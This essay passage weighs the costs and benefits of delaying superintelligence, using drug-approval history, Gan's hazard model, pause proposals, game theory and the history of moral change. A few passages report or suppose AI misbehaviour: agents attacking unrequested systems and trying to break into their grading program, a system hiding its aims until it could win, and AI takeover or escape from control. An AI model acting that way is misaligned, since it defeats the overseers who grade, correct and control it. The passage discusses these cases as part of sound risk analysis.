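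Economists have tried to count the deaths that slow drug approval causes and the deaths it prevents. Dale Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths a decade, while the agency's extra strictness compared with other countries prevented 5,000 to 10,000. The wide range shows how rough the estimate is, and the article appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, which opposes most regulation. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, studied a 1992 law that let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. They found that faster approval gained patients the equivalent of well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe took away at most 56,000. But they calculated the gain by converting economic benefits into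 years of life, not by counting patients.

Deaths from slow drug approval are hard to notice. When a drug damages someone's liver, the family may sue, newspapers may report it, and an official may lose a job, but the family of a man who dies of a heart attack because a drug is still under review attributes his death to his heart, not to the delay. Officials therefore have a reason to be slower than patients would want, and leaders deciding on an AI launch might have the same reason.

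People also overlook the deaths that regulation prevents. If a regulator turns down a dangerous drug, nobody knows who would have died from it. Thalidomide is famous partly because other countries sold it, so Americans could see what they had escaped. Studies of faster approval include the victims of unsafe drugs that reached patients, but they can easily miss the benefit of keeping other unsafe drugs off the market or discouraging companies from proposing them.

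A single drug can involve both kinds of error. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 lives a year in the United States. Doctors then found that it could damage patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use. It had probably saved many people and seriously harmed others, and the full harm became clear only after years of use.

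Studies of drug approval show why the deaths that a delay causes should be counted, but they are weak evidence that faster is better with superintelligence. Faster approval came out ahead in those studies partly because the mistakes were small and regulators could take a bad drug off the market. Neither would be true of a launch that kills everyone. Regulators can also approve one cancer drug early while they keep testing another, but if superintelligence arrives as one system that affects everyone, nobody can launch it only for the patients who want to take the risk.

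### Whether medicine needs general AI

A delay would lead to far fewer deaths if people could get the cures without superintelligence. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its creators at Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It can't write computer viruses or run a company. In a discussion of Barnett's argument for acceleration, one reader said that scientific advances so far seemed to come from tools like AlphaFold, while language models had caused most of the problems. The reader concluded that people could speed up the first kind of AI and slow down the second.

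Barnett replied that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general agents that can do many different jobs. Medical progress requires people to discover a treatment, manufacture it and deliver it, and each step depends on other industries. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given patients MRI scanners, because the machines needed other inventions, including large plants to make liquid helium. Barnett therefore doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse ageing. He adds that general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without losing much of the benefit.

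The history of CRISPR supports his point about discovery. Someone had to notice that an odd feature of bacteria could become a tool for editing human genes, and a program that predicts protein shapes would not have revealed this. Amodei similarly argues that AI will transform biology by doing everything biologists do, not just by analyzing their data.

But the MRI example also weakens Barnett's case for hurrying. If cures depend on whole new industries, a superintelligence would have to build those industries too. Factories, power plants and clinics take years to build even with perfect plans, so the benefits would arrive slowly, and other research would have more time to supply some of them. Barnett's best answer is that general agents would speed up construction as well. They might, but this is a larger claim than saying they would design better drugs.

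His claim that usefulness and danger go together is partly right. A system that understands viruses well enough to design vaccines for any of them could probably help someone design a worse virus. But the danger also depends on what people let a system do. A hospital could use an AI that proposes drugs and plans experiments without giving it money, internet access or the power to improve itself. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrict their systems, and isn't a fixed probability that comes with the technology. This is easier to believe of a research assistant than of a superintelligence, which might get around the restrictions.

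Companies already sell AI systems that are more general than AlphaFold but short of superintelligence. These systems can write research software and read thousands of papers, and most proposals for a pause would let scientists keep using them. The drugs now closest to approval came from tools far short of general AI. If existing and narrower systems could provide 60% of the benefit in the case where ageing is solved, a year's delay would lead to about 22 million additional deaths instead of 56 million. Nobody knows the true share, and for ageing it may be close to zero. The share would also depend on the terms of the pause. Under a ban on research into better algorithms, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, medical tools might stop improving too, unless the law exempted them.

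## What delay buys in safety

Anyone who recommends a delay needs to estimate how much it would lower launch risk. A reduction of about 0.8 percentage points would be enough to justify a year's delay, and a much smaller one would be enough for people who count future generations or expect little from AI medicine. But nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's first model, if the risk starts at 50%, the best choice ranges from launching immediately to waiting nearly ten years, depending on that speed.

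### Danger from each step and danger from each day

Step hazard is the risk that comes with training each stronger system. Nobody has seen how the new system behaves, and it may go wrong however long developers took to build it. State hazard is the risk that a system already in use will escape control, and it recurs every month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares step hazard to a mountaineer's risk on each stretch of the climb and state hazard to the risk of each day spent high up.

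Suppose that superintelligence is ten steps away, that each step carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and that each month adds a 1% risk. At one step a month, the total risk is about 26%. At one step every two months, it is about 33%, because the same steps take twice as long. If the slower pace gave researchers time to halve both kinds of risk, the total would be about 18%. Slowing down therefore helps only if people learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the extra exposure.

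### When another month of pause pays

Gan, an economist, works out when that happens. In his model, danger adds up over time as cumulative hazard, and a cumulative hazard of H means that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Another month of pause lowers the cumulative hazard by

m × A − w

Here A is all the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the state hazard of pausing for that month. w excludes step hazard because a paused lab takes no steps. The formula assumes that the lab afterwards follows the path it would have followed without the pause, and that what researchers learn also protects against every later system.

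Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. It estimates that at full speed, AI would need about 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating the best human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that humans lose control along the way. At the start of this period, A is 1.39, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the hazard by 0.117 and the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points. A month's pause becomes less valuable as AI gets stronger, because standing still gets more dangerous and new knowledge has less remaining danger to prevent. From about the sixteenth month, pausing does more harm than good.

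In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the model would produce the 40% figure, which is the AI Futures Project's judgment of what strict regulation could achieve. The model shows what follows from that judgment but is not independent evidence for it.

The table therefore varies both inputs, using Gan's formula and keeping the danger of standing still proportional to the total danger. Gan notes that one group of forecasters puts the risk of an AI takeover at 25%, and that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%.

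| Risk without a pause | Research as productive as Gan assumes | A tenth as productive | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 points lower | 3 points lower | 0.7 points higher |
| 25% | 15 points lower | 1.7 points lower | 0.4 points higher |
| 10% | 6 points lower | 0.8 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

For people who ignore future generations, a year's pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is 10% or more, the pause meets that threshold unless safety research is less than about a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. If the risk is only 1%, the pause would lower it by about 0.6 points even with productive research, so it would not be worthwhile for them. Barnett puts the risk very low, so he can reject a pause without being wrong about how research works.

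Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. Bostrom wants to wait until a finished system exists, because he expects safety research to go fastest then. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best. A later one does better if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of what researchers learned early goes out of date. The best time to start is then the tenth month, but this leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly below the 30% for an immediate pause. Gan also assumes that a powerful system stays in use during a pause, while Bostrom assumes that researchers keep it confined. If confinement worked, pausing would be much safer and a late pause more attractive.

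### Promising both safety and speed

Governments may want to promise that the danger will stay below some ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind a rival's. Gan asks when they can keep both promises. He sets the ceiling at about 5% a month for three leading companies combined and limits the delay to any milestone to one year, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

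Without any safety research, the strongest system in the scenario would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Even if a lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take nearly three months, and the whole reduction would take 17. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's grace. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes more than 30 months, and no policy can both meet the ceiling and finish on time.

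Gan proposes that a lab spend a year on safety research alone and then develop its systems at the original pace. By then it would have four times as much computing power, so the original pace would take an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and the rest could go to safety. This keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level it cuts the risk from 75% to 8%. Customers would get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The plan works only if the lab obeys, a rival is no faster than expected, and lessons from today's systems still apply to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge goes out of date, research would also have to be more productive than he assumes.

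### Getting through the danger faster

Gan's table entries for useless research reflect an older argument for speed. As Bostrom summarizes it, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but too poor to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they care more about safety relative to further consumption, so faster growth could end this period sooner and raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

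If the dangerous period lasts twenty years at a 1% risk a year, the total risk is about 18%. If faster growth shortens the period to ten years but raises the yearly risk to 1.5%, the total falls to 14%. Aschenbrenner later worked on this argument with the economist Philip Trammell, and they separate risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. Hurrying reduces only the first. If most of the danger comes from the inventions themselves, hurrying reduces the total risk only a little, and it can raise the total if it makes people less careful with each invention. In the example, adding one dangerous invention with a 10% risk at the slow pace and a 20% risk at the fast pace makes the fast pace riskier overall, even if the yearly risk stays at 1%.

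The argument also depends on what protection requires. Growth helps with pandemics because rich countries can buy more vaccines and better shelters. Keeping control of a superintelligence may require an understanding that more money cannot quickly produce. Gan's results support the argument in cases where safety research fails. Under one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, companies would have to reserve large minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. In a version that slows development by a year, this raises the risk by about five points if the safety research teaches nothing, because companies spend longer with each dangerous system. Forcing companies to do their research with older models raises it by 17 points. A year's pause at the start is better than a permanently slower pace in this case. It lowers the risk by almost five points, because the lab's computing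 power keeps growing during the pause and the lab then passes more quickly through the most dangerous levels.

### Whether technologies become safe through use

Barnett doubts that people can learn much by waiting. Engineers could not have designed a modern airliner by thinking about the Wright brothers' plane for fifty years. They had to fly planes and study the crashes. If AI is similar, a pause would keep people from gaining the experience they need to make it safe.

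Safety research does depend partly on building and using more capable AI systems, and some people who want to slow down agree. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when AI systems could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about later dangers, he argues, was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's systems are worth studying because developers have built and used them. An incident during use in 2026 helped change his mind. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

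But aviation also became safer through pauses. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, Britain withdrew the plane from service. Engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal tore. The pause let people find out what was wrong before more passengers died, and a redesigned Comet carried passengers again in 1958.

Learning from accidents also requires survivors. A plane crash kills a few hundred people at most, and everyone else benefits from the investigation. Amodei warns that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over much of the internet. Using AI helps people correct failures that they notice and can repair, but a system clever enough to hide its aims until it could win would give no warning. Barnett's argument is therefore good evidence for letting people use weaker systems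 widely, but only weak evidence for launching a superintelligence. Applying it to that step also requires assuming, as he does, that the dangers will appear gradually.

### How a pause can go wrong

Even if time would help, a pause might not give governments the time they intended. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which an attempted pause could backfire. Research could continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. If the law exempted national security, research would shift from companies to armies, with less public oversight, more interest in weapons, and a greater risk of someone using AI to seize power. Under an international ban, some countries might cheat and others might accuse them of cheating, which could lead to conflict.

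Bostrom's most technical worry is an overhang. While governments stop companies from training stronger systems, chips and algorithms could keep improving, and companies could use all those improvements at once when the pause ended. AI would then leap ahead instead of improving steadily, and people would have had less practice living with weaker systems. Gan's result that a useless pause still lowers the risk depends on the opposite assumption, that a leap is no more dangerous than gradual progress to the same level. He acknowledges that if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up quickly could add risk.

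To enforce a pause, a government might also create surveillance powers that push society in a totalitarian direction. People who meant to stop for two years might never restart, either because the public came to see superintelligence as shameful or because they kept putting off the frightening moment. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in and keeps balking at the cold water. Even a failed campaign for a pause could do harm. If activists predict disaster and none comes, people may ignore later warnings, and a hard push for a pause may lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

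These are reasonable worries, but Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of them is, and several would apply without a pause, since armies are already interested in AI and companies are already racing. He also says that even an unsuccessful campaign may have benefits, such as more money for safety research. The risk that a campaign fails is a reason to choose its timing carefully, but it doesn't show that a pause agreed on by governments would be bad.

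The effects of a pause also depend heavily on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up some of its lead, because this needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But such leads are now a few months at most. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to drag on or push work into the military. A worldwide ban leaves fewer places for work to move to, which also makes it the most likely to become permanent.

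Defenders of a slowdown have proposed ways around these problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants the United States and China to slow down together and verify each other's compliance, which addresses cheating and relocation. According to Axios' *First look*, a July 2026 report on the plan, he also wants companies to be transparent about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders can check their safety work. Open research would make military projects harder to hide, but it would also make the work easier to copy.

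Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people can benefit from growth only if they avoid the risks. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowdown in which the world economy might still double every year. If so, a recession is unlikely and most of the medical benefits might arrive anyway. But an economy growing that fast would already contain very powerful AI, and people would be exposed to its state hazard for years. The plan lowers the total risk only if researchers learn quickly enough to offset that exposure.

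### How long the current proposals would delay AI

People now talking about slowing AI have very different lengths of delay in mind. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to change pace now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but such tools could make a later pause quicker to arrange and easier to verify.

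Amodei wrote in November that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve itself. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic will begin with 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how well it pursues the goals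 its developers intend. Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait after each new system delays superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous system, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's plan would not provide the extra year or two of safety work he hopes for. He has other measures in mind, but the wait is the only one with a stated length.

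The longest delay is in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the group, told Axios that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

The table shows how much each of these delays would have to reduce extinction risk to be justified for someone who counts only people now alive. The figures are based on the assumption that, without a delay, superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, so the real requirement is lower.

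| Proposal | Delay to superintelligence | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None for now | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 37 days | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait for every leading company | About four months | 0.3 points |
| Amodei's hoped-for extra time | One to two years | 0.8 to 1.6 points |
| *AI 2040* | Ten years | 8 points |

The short waits are easy to justify for anyone who thinks the risk is more than a few percent and the time would be of some use. Anthropic promises only that, during its 14-day wait, it won't use the new model for research on making AI more capable, so its safety researchers can still study the model and use it in their work. This wait is similar in form to the pause Bostrom recommends, but much shorter than the months or years he has in mind.

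Bostrom's first model supports the ten-year delay if the risk is 50% and research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk would fall to about 18% in a decade, a drop of about 32 points when only eight are required. If the risk is 10% and falls at the same pace, a decade removes only about six points, and people who count only themselves and their contemporaries should launch earlier. But the plan would let narrower AI keep improving medicine, so fewer people would die waiting than the table assumes. For someone who counts future generations, either case favors the decade as long as other dangers stay small. Gan's model does not support one country delaying that long alone, because its rival would overtake it after about a year, so the decade requires an agreement.

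Some critics think all of this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developing AI to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might separate self-improving AI from the danger point, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add only twelve weeks. He wants to stop the car. His comparison is apt for someone who doesn't know where the edge is, but stopping AI would help only if people used the time to find out where the danger begins.

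### Whether countries would gain from a moratorium

A common objection to any long delay is that no country would accept one while its rival carried on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In the model, two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing brings none. The outcome depends on how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad each country thinks a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

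A simplified version of the game, with invented odds, shows when a joint pause can hold. Two equal countries compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If only one races, it wins nine times in ten, but its winning system has a 15% chance of escaping control, in which case nobody gets the prize and each country loses C. The racer can therefore expect 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 only when C is below about 2. So if both countries think a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as victory would be good, neither gains by breaking a joint pause.

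Starting the pause is harder. If its rival is racing, a country that stops will probably lose the race and still face the rival's dangerous system. Stopping alone is the better choice only when C is above about 22. When C is between 2 and 22, each country prefers to do what the other does, so whether they both pause depends on trust.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. When the feared catastrophe is mild compared with the prize, both countries race, especially if they are almost level. When it is severe enough, both pause without needing an agreement. Between these extremes, either the countries need to trust each other in order to pause, or the leader pauses while the weaker country races to catch up. A joint pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate doubt that superintelligence is possible.

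The paper concludes that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest. It concedes that the conditions for this seem limited at present, but suggests they are becoming more common as fear of losing control spreads. Its evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which show what researchers and the public think but are only an indirect guide to how presidents and generals weigh the danger. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That is a reason to check the paper's assumptions, though anyone can follow its logic.

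The most generous assumption is that pausing removes the risk altogether. In the simplified game, countries would then need to think a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good before a joint pause was safe from cheating. If a pause lowered the risk only from 15% to 10%, they would need to think it seven times as bad. The less a pause reduces the risk, the harder it is to keep going, since each country gives up a chance of winning for less protection. Progress in safety research, or evidence that the research was working, could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, because both governments would then have something to gain by waiting.

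## Whether reflection would happen and be heeded

People might spend the years gained from a ten-year treaty much as they spent the previous ten. The case for waiting for better values depends on people using the time to improve their values and then acting on what they learn. In the earlier example of filling a galaxy with barely happy minds, learning first is worth 30p, where p is the probability that people do both. Some critics think p is tiny because no society could put off its big decisions for long enough. Others think p is smallest in the futures where people would most need to change their minds.

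### Holding the world still

In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea of a long reflection. He argues that most large changes begin with millions of people making small choices that push in the same direction, not with a large decision. Within a few decades, the result is too expensive to undo. For example, as people bought cars, shops moved to the edge of town, and moving everything back would now be very expensive.

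Governments have to watch a limited number of arsenals and laboratories to prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but to prevent every ordinary change for centuries they would have to control much of what people buy, build and teach. Hanson thinks this would take a very intrusive world government. Ord had hoped for only the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everybody.

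Hanson also thinks the wait would change people. After centuries of debating values while little else happened, many would think the world should stay static. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group who liked things as they were could prolong it forever. Bostrom describes pauses that never end because people are afraid to restart, but Hanson's would continue because people had come to approve of it.

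*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) raises related doubts, including whether humanity could make itself safe without first making the kind of decision it meant to postpone. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* describes this criticism in more detail. To remove nearly all existential risk, people would probably have to settle questions about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, which are the questions they wanted to reflect on.

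Stocker also doubts that anyone can solve moral philosophy in the abstract, because people may need real situations to find out what they value. Philosophers in 1900 could hardly have worked out when a patient on a ventilator is dead, because there were no ventilators. For the same reason, someone who waits for moral clarity about digital minds before building any might wait a long time. I think this is Stocker's strongest point, though it supports small, reversible trials more than haste.

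Stocker's other doubts are easier to answer. Stocker suggests that there may be no single best future to discover, but Ord would accept a fair compromise between different ideals. Stocker also asks why people who had done philosophy together for 10,000 years would want to stop. They might not, but a society could keep arguing about ethics while acting on the conclusions it had already reached.

### Postponing only a few decisions

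The best reply to Hanson is the one Ord gave other critics, that people need to hold off on only a few radical steps. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, in a research agenda that MichaelA quotes, asks whether a long reflection would be warranted before one immense decision, such as whether to spread to the stars. Enforcing a ban on interstellar settlement would take inspectors at launch sites but no control over what people buy or teach, so cities, languages and religions could go on changing.

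Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas, for a limited time, to think about especially important actions. But he rejects a clear line between irreversible changes and merely expensive ones, arguing that with enough money and cooperation people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. People could reverse changes to cities, but nobody could call back ships that left a thousand years ago at close to the speed of light. Even where the difference is one of degree, it is large enough to guide policy.

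Defenders of reflection also point out that how bad Hanson's static world looks depends on the alternative. A world government seems a terrible thing to accept if humanity would otherwise muddle along as usual, but people who favor a long reflection usually expect muddling along to end in extinction or in some group's permanent rule. They add that for most of history people lived with very little change. Hanson has said he would prefer a future of rapidly multiplying computer copies of human minds, with no special constraints, to a reflection that lasted forever. Many people would prefer the reflection, so part of this dispute is about values rather than feasibility.

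The narrow proposal is weakest when the postponed thing would soon benefit the people postponing it. A society that paid for Alzheimer's research could hardly keep up a thousand-year ban on every drug that let people live past 120. Superintelligence is more like such a drug than like interstellar settlement, because companies expect to profit from it and patients hope it will cure them. MacAskill's version of the proposal, in which reflection comes after the launch of superintelligence, is therefore more believable than Ord's.

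### Why later generations might not use the option

People who want to prevent extinction often appeal to option value too. They argue that if humanity survives, wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make that choice.

Rozendal breaks this argument into steps. First, we are deeply unsure about our aims. Second, when we are unsure, it is very valuable to keep our ability to recognize what is good and steer towards it. Third, preventing extinction keeps that ability, so it has great option value. Rozendal rejects the second step. An option is worth a lot when people don't know whether they will need it and can't get it back once they lose it, and human civilization meets both conditions. But people must also be able to use the option once they learn they need it.

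Rozendal therefore asks whether a future society would be able and willing to change course, since it would have the option only if it were both. Such a society would be wise, powerful and well coordinated, so its future would probably be good anyway. The futures people fear most come from societies that lack at least one of these qualities. Keeping the option open is also dangerous, because a few ambitious people could use the power to end humanity even when the future looked wonderful.

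Brauner and Grosse-Holz say in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that, to make a better decision about space than we could, later generations would need better values or a better understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also need to be unselfish enough to give up the profits and coordinated enough to stop every group from leaving. A little progress on each would not help, because people who fell short on any of them might settle space regardless. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI that people have lost control of. These agents would not consider whether they should settle space.

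They illustrate this with invented numbers for the value of settling space. They assume that good and indifferent actors are equally likely to run the future. They also assume that ideal reflection is equally likely to lead us to a view that cares mainly about preventing bad things or to a balanced view that also values creating good ones.

| View we would hold after reflection | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
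|---|---|---|
| Mainly preventing bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

Without the option, the four outcomes average −3.75. With it, good actors who hold the first view stay at home, which raises the average to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. Turning the −100 into a zero would be worth 25, but the option doesn't change that outcome. In a separate model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option's value at 0.07. They say it would be worth more to people whose uncertainty is mostly moral, and nothing to people who are unsure only whether future agents will be altruistic.

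*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor 2018) applies the same reasoning to moral views that in practice recommend making bad outcomes less likely. Some people hold that even someone who strongly favors such a view should work on preventing extinction and leave the moral question to later generations. Gloor objects that people would then act on a suffering-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful and altruistic thinkers are already in charge. If things go badly wrong before then, nobody with those values will be in a position to act on them.

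Gloor concedes that option value still makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Some suffering would remain for people to prevent even after a long reflection. Later generations will also know more, and might find that failing to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe matters more than we think. And if reflection led most people to value creating happiness, they would probably create a lot of it, so by that standard the future would be worth more than it now appears. Gloor thinks these points matter a great deal to someone who already gives substantial weight to such a view, but can't make preventing extinction the top priority for someone who thinks it has only a small chance of being right.

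DiGiovanni describes two ways people could lose the option without dying out. Settlers might leave Earth before humanity had reflected enough, and the distances between their colonies would make it very hard to agree. A verdict reached on Earth could take thousands of years to arrive, and the colonists could ignore it. Or AI agents might permanently disempower humans and cause suffering on a vast scale. In both cases, as in extinction, people with typical human values would no longer control the future, so option value is a reason to prevent all three outcomes, not just extinction.

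### What this does to the value of waiting

These writers mainly argue against people who would prevent extinction and leave everything else to their descendants. A delay before superintelligence is different because it could change who controls the future. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's example, raising the chance of good actors from 50% to 55% adds about 5 to the average, twice as much as the option does.

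The galaxy example, in which acting at once is worth 50 on average and learning the truth first is worth 80, gives a similar result. If there is a 20% chance that cruel rulers take over whether or not people wait, and their rule is worth −150, the advantage of waiting falls from 30 to 24, before subtracting losses from the delay. This assumes that everyone else always learns the truth and acts on it. The advantage falls because waiting gains nothing in the fifth of cases where the rulers take over.

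If waiting also changes the chance of a takeover by d, its advantage becomes

24 − 230d

because each extra takeover replaces an outcome worth 80 with one worth −150. If the wait makes a takeover ten percentage points likelier, the advantage drops to 1. If it makes a takeover ten points less likely, the advantage nearly doubles, to 47.

Now suppose that people who stay in control reflect well and heed the result only half the time, so that p for them is 50%. The advantage becomes 12 − 215d. Halving p halves what people gain from learning but hardly changes what they gain from keeping cruel rulers out. Someone can therefore doubt that humanity will ever do much moral philosophy and still favor a delay that makes a takeover less likely. If a delay makes a takeover much more likely, even someone who trusts humanity to reflect well should oppose it.

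### How long moral change has taken

History gives some idea of how much moral change to expect from a delay of a given length. Slavery existed for thousands of years before anyone built a lasting movement to end it. Four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against it in 1688. Campaigners in London founded a society to abolish the British slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free most of the enslaved people in the empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888 and Mauritania only in 1981.

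Women won the vote in less time. In 1848 a hundred people signed a declaration of women's rights at Seneca Falls, New York. American women won a constitutional right to vote in 1920, when only one signer, Charlotte Woodward, is known to have been alive. New Zealand had let women vote in national elections since 1893. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in 1959 and accepted it by a similar margin in 1971.

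The Swiss result is encouraging for a ten-year pause, but it came after a century of campaigning and after most other countries had made the change. A society starting from scratch on a new question, such as the rights of digital minds, would probably need generations. Governments are now discussing pauses lasting from weeks to ten years. These could help people prevent a takeover or write better laws, but would rarely be long enough for a whole society to change its values.

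Values can also get worse. New Jersey let women who owned enough property vote until 1807, when its legislature took the right away. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it lasted until 1848. Louisiana had more than 130,000 Black men registered to vote in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after it adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them. Germany in the 1920s had some of the world's best universities and a liberal constitution, and within twenty years its government was murdering millions of people.

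This record is also hard to read as evidence of progress because we judge the past by our own values, so any path that ended with those values would look like progress to us. A slaveholder from 1750 who saw the modern world might think morality had decayed. I don't think this is a good reason to doubt that abolition was an improvement, but it does mean that the trend alone can't show that people's values will improve from now on.

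### Argument, money and revolt

Whether a delay would help also depends on what caused these changes. If they came mostly from arguments, a quiet period for thinking might produce more of them. Arguments clearly contributed. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, although most of them had nothing to gain from ending it.

Wealth can give people the time and education to reconsider their values, but it can also give them more to lose by doing so. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery largely because its sugar colonies were no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that they were still profitable when Parliament acted. In the United States, prosperity strengthened slavery. Cotton made planters rich, and the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in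 1860.

Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. They defeated the French army in Haiti and founded an independent state there in 1804. Up to 60,000 rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the British Parliament passed its abolition law within two years. American slavery ended only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

Historians still disagree about how much each of these causes contributed, but good arguments seldom won without pressure from people who had something at stake. This matters for p because chickens cannot petition or revolt, and digital minds or people under a ruler with an AI-run army might not be able to either. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes MacAskill and his co-authors for assuming, without argument, that reflection is how people come to hold correct moral views, and the history of abolition makes this a fair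 complaint.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely that some people will come to care about what is really good, and get much of what they want by trading with everyone else, than that everyone will reach the same view. In a summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says that a near-best future is very unlikely by default and that people would have to try hard to bring it about.

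Britain made an ugly bargain of this kind in 1833. The government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of its yearly spending, while the people it freed got no money and most had to keep working for their former owners for several years. But the bargain ended slavery across most of the empire without a civil war. It suggests that a minority with strong moral views can achieve a lot by paying off its opponents, but also that people excluded from the negotiations may bear part of the burden.

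### Thinking in a stagnant world

Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that people might reason worse under less pressure, not better as advocates of waiting usually assume. A tribe with false beliefs about animals goes hungry, a firm that misunderstands its customers goes bankrupt, and an army that misjudges the world loses battles. These pressures teach people to think carefully, and the habit may carry over into moral philosophy.

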